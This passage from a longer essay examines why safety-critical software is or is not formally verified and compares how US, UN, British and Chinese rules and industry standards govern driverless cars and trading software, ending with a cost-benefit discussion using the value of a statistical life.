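| Railway signalling | lives | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Flight control | lives | no | mostly | yes | at some makers |
| Perception in cars | lives | no | no | no | no |

In this table, whether a failure costs money or lives does little to predict whether the software has been formally verified. Two of the three money rows have at least some proofs, and so do two of the three rows where lives are at stake. Clear requirements are a much better predictor. Division has a definition, and "no two trains in the same section of track" is nearly as simple. But nobody has a definition of a pedestrian in a camera image, so even a carmaker with unlimited money and a strong commitment to safety could not get the proof it would most want, that its software recognizes pedestrians correctly.

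The table has only six rows, and a different selection might show another pattern. It also doesn't show why companies don't carry out feasible proofs. MCAS was a small function, and the rule about a single failed sensor would have been easy to state. Car software offers similar opportunities. For example, a model checker found two crashes in the planner that Bosch and CARIAD developed. Clear requirements make a proof possible, but someone still needs a reason to pay for it.

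Many companies use formal verification because it saves work. Amazon's cloud services are an example from outside aviation and blockchains. Its engineers modelled a method of keeping copies of data consistent, and a model checker found a fault that appeared only after 35 steps and that reviews and tests had missed. Finding it before anyone wrote the program saved about two months on a four-month project. Bernardi and colleagues report that Amazon's engineers typically needed two or three weeks to learn formal verification well enough to get useful results.

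The value of a proof also depends on whether faults can be corrected later. Intel could not repair a Pentium's division table after selling the chip, and developers often cannot change a smart contract once it is running. When Waymo's software underestimated the damage from hitting a utility pole, the company could correct every car in the fleet with an update. Releasing driving software with faults still in it therefore costs less, provided that the first crash to reveal each fault damages property and does not hurt anyone.

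Regulation gives railway and aviation companies more reason to use formal verification. The European standard for railway software recommends formal methods for the most critical functions, and aircraft makers can submit certain proofs in place of required tests. Proofs save Airbus and Dassault money partly because those tests are so expensive. Intel paid for proofs without a comparable rule, so regulation is not always necessary. It is most useful where the people at risk are neither the company's customers nor its shareholders, like the woman crossing the road in Tempe.

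## What the law requires before the software is used

Some railway and aviation rules recommend proofs or accept them in place of tests. No rule described below requires a proof for a driverless car. In the United States, a company can start carrying passengers without showing any federal regulator how well its software drives. Other countries are introducing stricter rules.

### Self-certification in the United States

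In the United States, NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet them, and NHTSA investigates if a certified car appears not to. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lamps, mirrors and airbags. They date from when every car had a licensed human driver, so none covers how well software drives.

Tesla certified its Cybercab this way, although the car has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. On 3 September 2026, the day paid rides began in Austin, NHTSA opened an inquiry. It covers about 1,000 vehicles, according to the opening record, NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Investigators want to know how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards don't apply to such a car. Tesla had until 30 October to give sworn answers, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla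 Cybercab Answers* (2026). *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla answered all 21 questions, but that the public version of its reply contains no information. Because the inquiry is mainly about equipment, even a full public reply might reveal little about how the car drives.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, tried the same approach in July 2022, certifying its own vehicle instead of seeking an exemption. NHTSA called the company an outlier for this, demanded an explanation that September, and closed the matter after granting Zoox permission to run demonstrations. On 31 July 2026, Zoox received a two-year exemption from parts of eight standards, including those for wipers, mirrors and brakes. It can now build and commercially deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely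 Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

To grant the exemption, NHTSA had to find that the vehicle was at least as safe overall as a car that meets every standard. But Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes the agency as stating that "there are no performance requirements" for a system that replaces the driver, and that it cannot demand a higher level of safety when deciding on an exemption. The agency can assess whether the car stops as quickly as one with a brake pedal, for example, but that does not show whether the software will brake for a child.

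Under NHTSA's conditions, Zoox must use remote operators based in the United States and publish maps of where its vehicles run, Carrier Management (2026) reports. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* explains that the agency will also issue "Operational Authorizations", which let a company start under one set of terms and apply for wider ones later. Oddly, Zoox, which admitted that its car did not meet the standards, now operates under closer federal supervision than a company that simply declares compliance.

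States fill some of the gap. California requires permits for testing and for carrying passengers. In November 2026, its Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Texas also requires authorisation, but grants it largely on the basis of the company's own statements about its cars.

NHTSA has been considering federal standards for driving software since at least December 2020, when its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* invited comments on how to write them. The agency is now funding a group of experts to help, at $5 million over three years, and its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, expects the first standards before the end of the Trump administration. One legal difficulty is that American vehicle standards must be objective, which courts have taken to mean that repeating a test on the same car should give the same result. A rule that a car must drive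 "carefully near schools" would fail that requirement. A machine-checked proof would arguably meet it, since the checker returns the same result every time, but the agency would still have to decide which assumptions a company may make in the proof.

### Approval under the UN, British and Chinese rules

Under the new UN rules, a manufacturer must convince someone outside the company that a car is safe before selling it. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the rules on 24 June 2026 in two legal forms with the same technical content. One, UN Regulation No. 185, covers cars, buses and trucks (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). It falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and Britain. Once one country that applies the regulation approves a car, the car can be sold in the others without further checks. The other form falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the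 United States, Canada and China, and it is not binding in a country until that country writes it into its own law.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the secretary of the working group that drafted them said they would take effect in January 2027. The later date is more plausible for the binding version because the 1958 agreement gives governments six months to object.

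The maker must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. It submits a safety case, along with an audited description of how it manages safety and results from simulation, test tracks and public roads. After launch, it must monitor the cars and report serious events. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied on these duties more than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". A formal proof could support the safety case but is not required.

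"Competent and careful" is a higher standard than average driving, but it is harder to measure because there are no crash rates for careful drivers alone. A numerical target might be no easier to enforce. *Safety-Critical Systems* (Thomas, 2017) describes guidance for aircraft under which a failure that would prevent safe flight should occur no more than about once in a billion hours. Demonstrating that with 99% confidence would take 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 500,000 years. Aviation regulators therefore have to rely on evidence about how engineers designed and checked the software, and that evidence can include proofs.

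Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. Before a car can legally drive itself, the government must authorise it as able to travel "safely and legally" without human control. The Act requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It does not require formal proof. A company takes legal responsibility for how each authorised car drives, and its managers can go to prison if it hides safety information. The operator of a service with nobody in charge on board also needs a licence. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, with permits for trial passenger services before then.

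In August 2026, China issued a mandatory national standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. 肖 (2026) reports in *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* that a draft revision of the road traffic law would also make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations committed while the system is driving. Joseph Sifakis, who criticised the use of simulated mileage as proof of safety, told the same reporter that China was writing rules and testing whether cars comply, whereas American companies mostly publish statistics they choose themselves. He thought China's approach might slow the technology but would be an advantage in the long run. However, his complaint about test coverage also applies to China's compliance tests.

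### ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600

Much of the evidence in an approval application follows three industry standards, although American law does not require any of them.

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor wire or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazard from A to D, with D the most serious, and the standard lists suitable methods for each rating. Formal verification of software units is "recommended" for C and D, and the standard makes no recommendation for or against it for A and B. A developer can usually meet the standard with code inspections, automated analysis and tests instead.

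A car's camera system can miss a child even when every part of the car works as designed. ISO 21448 covers this kind of danger. Developers look for conditions that trigger it, such as low sun or an unusual costume, and change the design or restrict where the car drives. They then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They do this mainly through analysis, simulation and test driving, and the standard does not require a formal proof.

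UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard written for vehicles without a human driver. Philip Koopman, whose work on following distances appeared earlier, led the drafting. A company writes a safety case, and an independent assessor checks it against a long list of topics. The standard sets no minimum mileage and requires no particular method. A company may offer a proof as evidence, but it must also justify the proof's assumptions.

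### A short safety case for parked cars

A safety case is an argument broken into claims, each with its own evidence. Suppose a company wants to show that its robotaxi can safely pass rows of parked vehicles on dry streets. It limits the speed there to 15 mph, and its main claim is that the car will stop for any pedestrian who steps out at least seven metres ahead. The supporting claims could be:

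| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The car stops within 6.6 metres if braking begins within 0.5 seconds and reaches 7 m/s² | Proof about a model of the car |
| The planner keeps to 15 mph beside parked vehicles and brakes for every listed pedestrian in or entering its path | Model checking of the planner's code |
| Perception lists a pedestrian within 0.3 seconds of her coming into view | Repeated tests with dummies |
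| Braking begins within another 0.2 seconds and reaches 7 m/s² | Track tests, maintenance records and a runtime monitor |
| Pedestrians rarely step out less than seven metres ahead | Recorded drives |

The company can prove the claims about stopping distance and the planner, as long as the models are right. The proof also shows exactly what the company must measure to support the other claims. For perception, 3,000 independent tests without a late detection would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 detections are late, but only in conditions like those tested. If the road is wet and braking falls to 3.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 9.8 metres to stop and the argument fails, so the company would have to add a lower speed for wet weather.

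The last claim takes the most judgement to assess. If a child steps out four metres ahead, the car hits her at about 13 mph. It could stop in time only if it passed the parked vehicles at about 10.6 mph or less. An assessor can ask for the lower speed, but no theorem determines whether the company must adopt it.

Companies write their own safety cases, and a bad one can be worse than none. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found the document full of errors and concluded that the people who compiled it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. An assessor can rerun a machine-checked proof without trusting the company, so proof is some of the strongest evidence in the table. But a reader impressed by the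 mathematics might pay too little attention to the tests with dummies.

### Rules for trading software

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a market access rule in 2010 that requires brokers who send orders to an exchange to have automatic controls. These must reject an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a set credit or capital limit, or if its price or size looks like a mistake. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. Knight Capital paid a $12 million penalty under the rule in 2013 because it lacked adequate controls.

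Regulation SCI, adopted in 2014, covers exchanges, clearing houses and some other trading venues. They must stress-test their systems, review them every year, and send the SEC a quarterly report of significant changes. If a serious fault occurs, they must notify the SEC immediately and send a written account within 24 hours. The regulation does not cover most brokers. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest ones, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

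Neither rule requires formal proof, and the SEC doesn't approve each trading program in advance. The main differences from the vehicle rules are:

| | US driverless cars | UN Regulation No. 185 | Britain's 2024 Act | Market access rule | Regulation SCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of software before use | no federal approval | yes | yes | no | no |
| Testing duty | no federal driving test | simulation, track and road | evidence for authorisation | yearly review of controls | stress tests and yearly review |
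| Incident reports | serious crashes within five days | serious safety events | set as conditions of authorisation | no special duty | immediately, then in writing within 24 hours |
| Power to halt | federal recalls; some states suspend permits | authority withdraws approval | government suspends authorisation | broker's controls block orders | venue must fix faults; SEC can suspend trading |
| Maximum penalty | about $139 million for related violations | national law; in the EU up to €30,000 per vehicle | fines set by regulations; prison for hiding safety information | about $1.2 million per violation or the gain, if larger; no overall cap | same as market access rule |

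The market access rule requires brokers to put a simple check between a complicated program and the market, much as Pek's safety layer stands between a planner and the road. US federal law does not require such a check on every manoeuvre a driverless car makes. The closest equivalent is a 2024 standard for automatic emergency braking, with a 2029 deadline. NHTSA would enforce it through track tests with dummy cars and dummy pedestrians.

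In the United States, federal rules are more specific about software that can lose money than about software that drives. This supports the claim about public concern, if concern means rules and penalties. The European rules are evidence against it. EU trading firms must test their algorithms and be able to cancel all their orders at once, but regulators don't have to approve each algorithm before use, whereas they will have to approve driving software under the UN regulation.

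The American gap has explanations other than indifference to deaths. A broker's computer can compare the exact size of an order with a fixed limit, whereas a check on a car's path depends on perception. Congress built vehicle law around equipment and left the licensing of drivers to the states, so when software became the driver, no federal agency was responsible for examining it. Carmakers also face recalls and lawsuits, which can cost much more than the fines in the table. But these explanations don't excuse the delay, since the SEC adopted a rule within months of the "flash crash" of May 2010, and NHTSA asked for comments on driving software almost six years ago.

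### The value of a statistical life

To decide how much a required safety measure may cost, regulators use the value of a statistical life. Thomas defines this as the total people would pay for a reduction in risk that prevents one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, the value is $13.7 million. That is the US Department of Transportation's figure in 2024 prices, which the department updates regularly. Economists estimate the value mostly by measuring how much more people earn in jobs with a slightly higher risk of death.

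Consider a proved safety layer that costs $30 million to develop and maintain for five years. Suppose a company runs 50,000 robotaxis, each driving 60,000 miles a year, and they are involved in 0.3 deaths per 100 million miles. That is nine deaths a year. If the layer would prevent a tenth of them, it saves 4.5 lives over the five years:

$$4.5 \times \$13.7 \text{ million} \approx \$62 \text{ million}$$

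The benefit is about twice the cost, so a regulator could justify requiring the layer. The least certain number is the share of deaths the layer would prevent, assumed here to be a tenth. If the share were only 4%, the benefit would drop to about $25 million and no longer cover the cost, unless the injuries prevented made up the difference.

Fleet size matters just as much. For a company with 5,000 cars, the same layer would prevent 0.45 deaths, a benefit worth about $6 million, which would not justify spending $30 million. Yet its passengers and the pedestrians near its cars face the same risk per mile as those of a larger fleet. Because copying software costs almost nothing, a regulator should count the benefit across every fleet that could use the layer, and small companies could share the cost.

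British workplace law is stricter. An employer has to reduce a risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so a measure can be compulsory even if it costs more than the official value of the lives it saves. Thomas quotes the regulator's examples of spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees, which is clearly excessive, and spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people, which is clearly not. For the small robotaxi fleet, the cost is almost five times the benefit. This falls between those extremes, and there is no fixed formula for deciding.

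Many people object that a life isn't something to buy and sell. Economists can answer that the figure prices small reductions in risk for strangers, not the life of a named person. A better objection is that the wage studies measure the risks workers accept for higher pay, but a child crossing the road never agreed to the risk from a robotaxi and gets nothing in return for it. Willingness to pay also rises with income. The Department of Transportation uses the same figure for rich and poor. This avoids the worst consequence, which would be to value poor people's safety less.

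The usual reply is that every safety budget implies a price per life, even if nobody writes it down. Suppose an agency rejects a $50 million measure that would save five lives and spends $100 million on one that saves two. It has refused to pay $10 million per life for the first measure and paid $50 million per life for the second, when it could have saved more people for less money. Without a common figure for the value of a life, nobody may notice the inconsistency.

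The same reasoning applies to the robotaxi's speed beside parked vehicles. Driving 100 metres at 10.6 mph instead of 15 takes about six seconds longer. If the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, the delay costs about 3.4 cents. Suppose the lower speed would prevent one death in every 300 million such stretches. The delays would then cost about $10 million per life saved, and a company that knew this and kept to 15 mph would be valuing a life at less than that. The calculation doesn't settle whether $13.7 million is the right figure, or whether the company should choose it. But a regulator who had the numbers could require the lower speed. Companies have good reason never to write them down, though, because jurors are hostile to companies that make such calculations.
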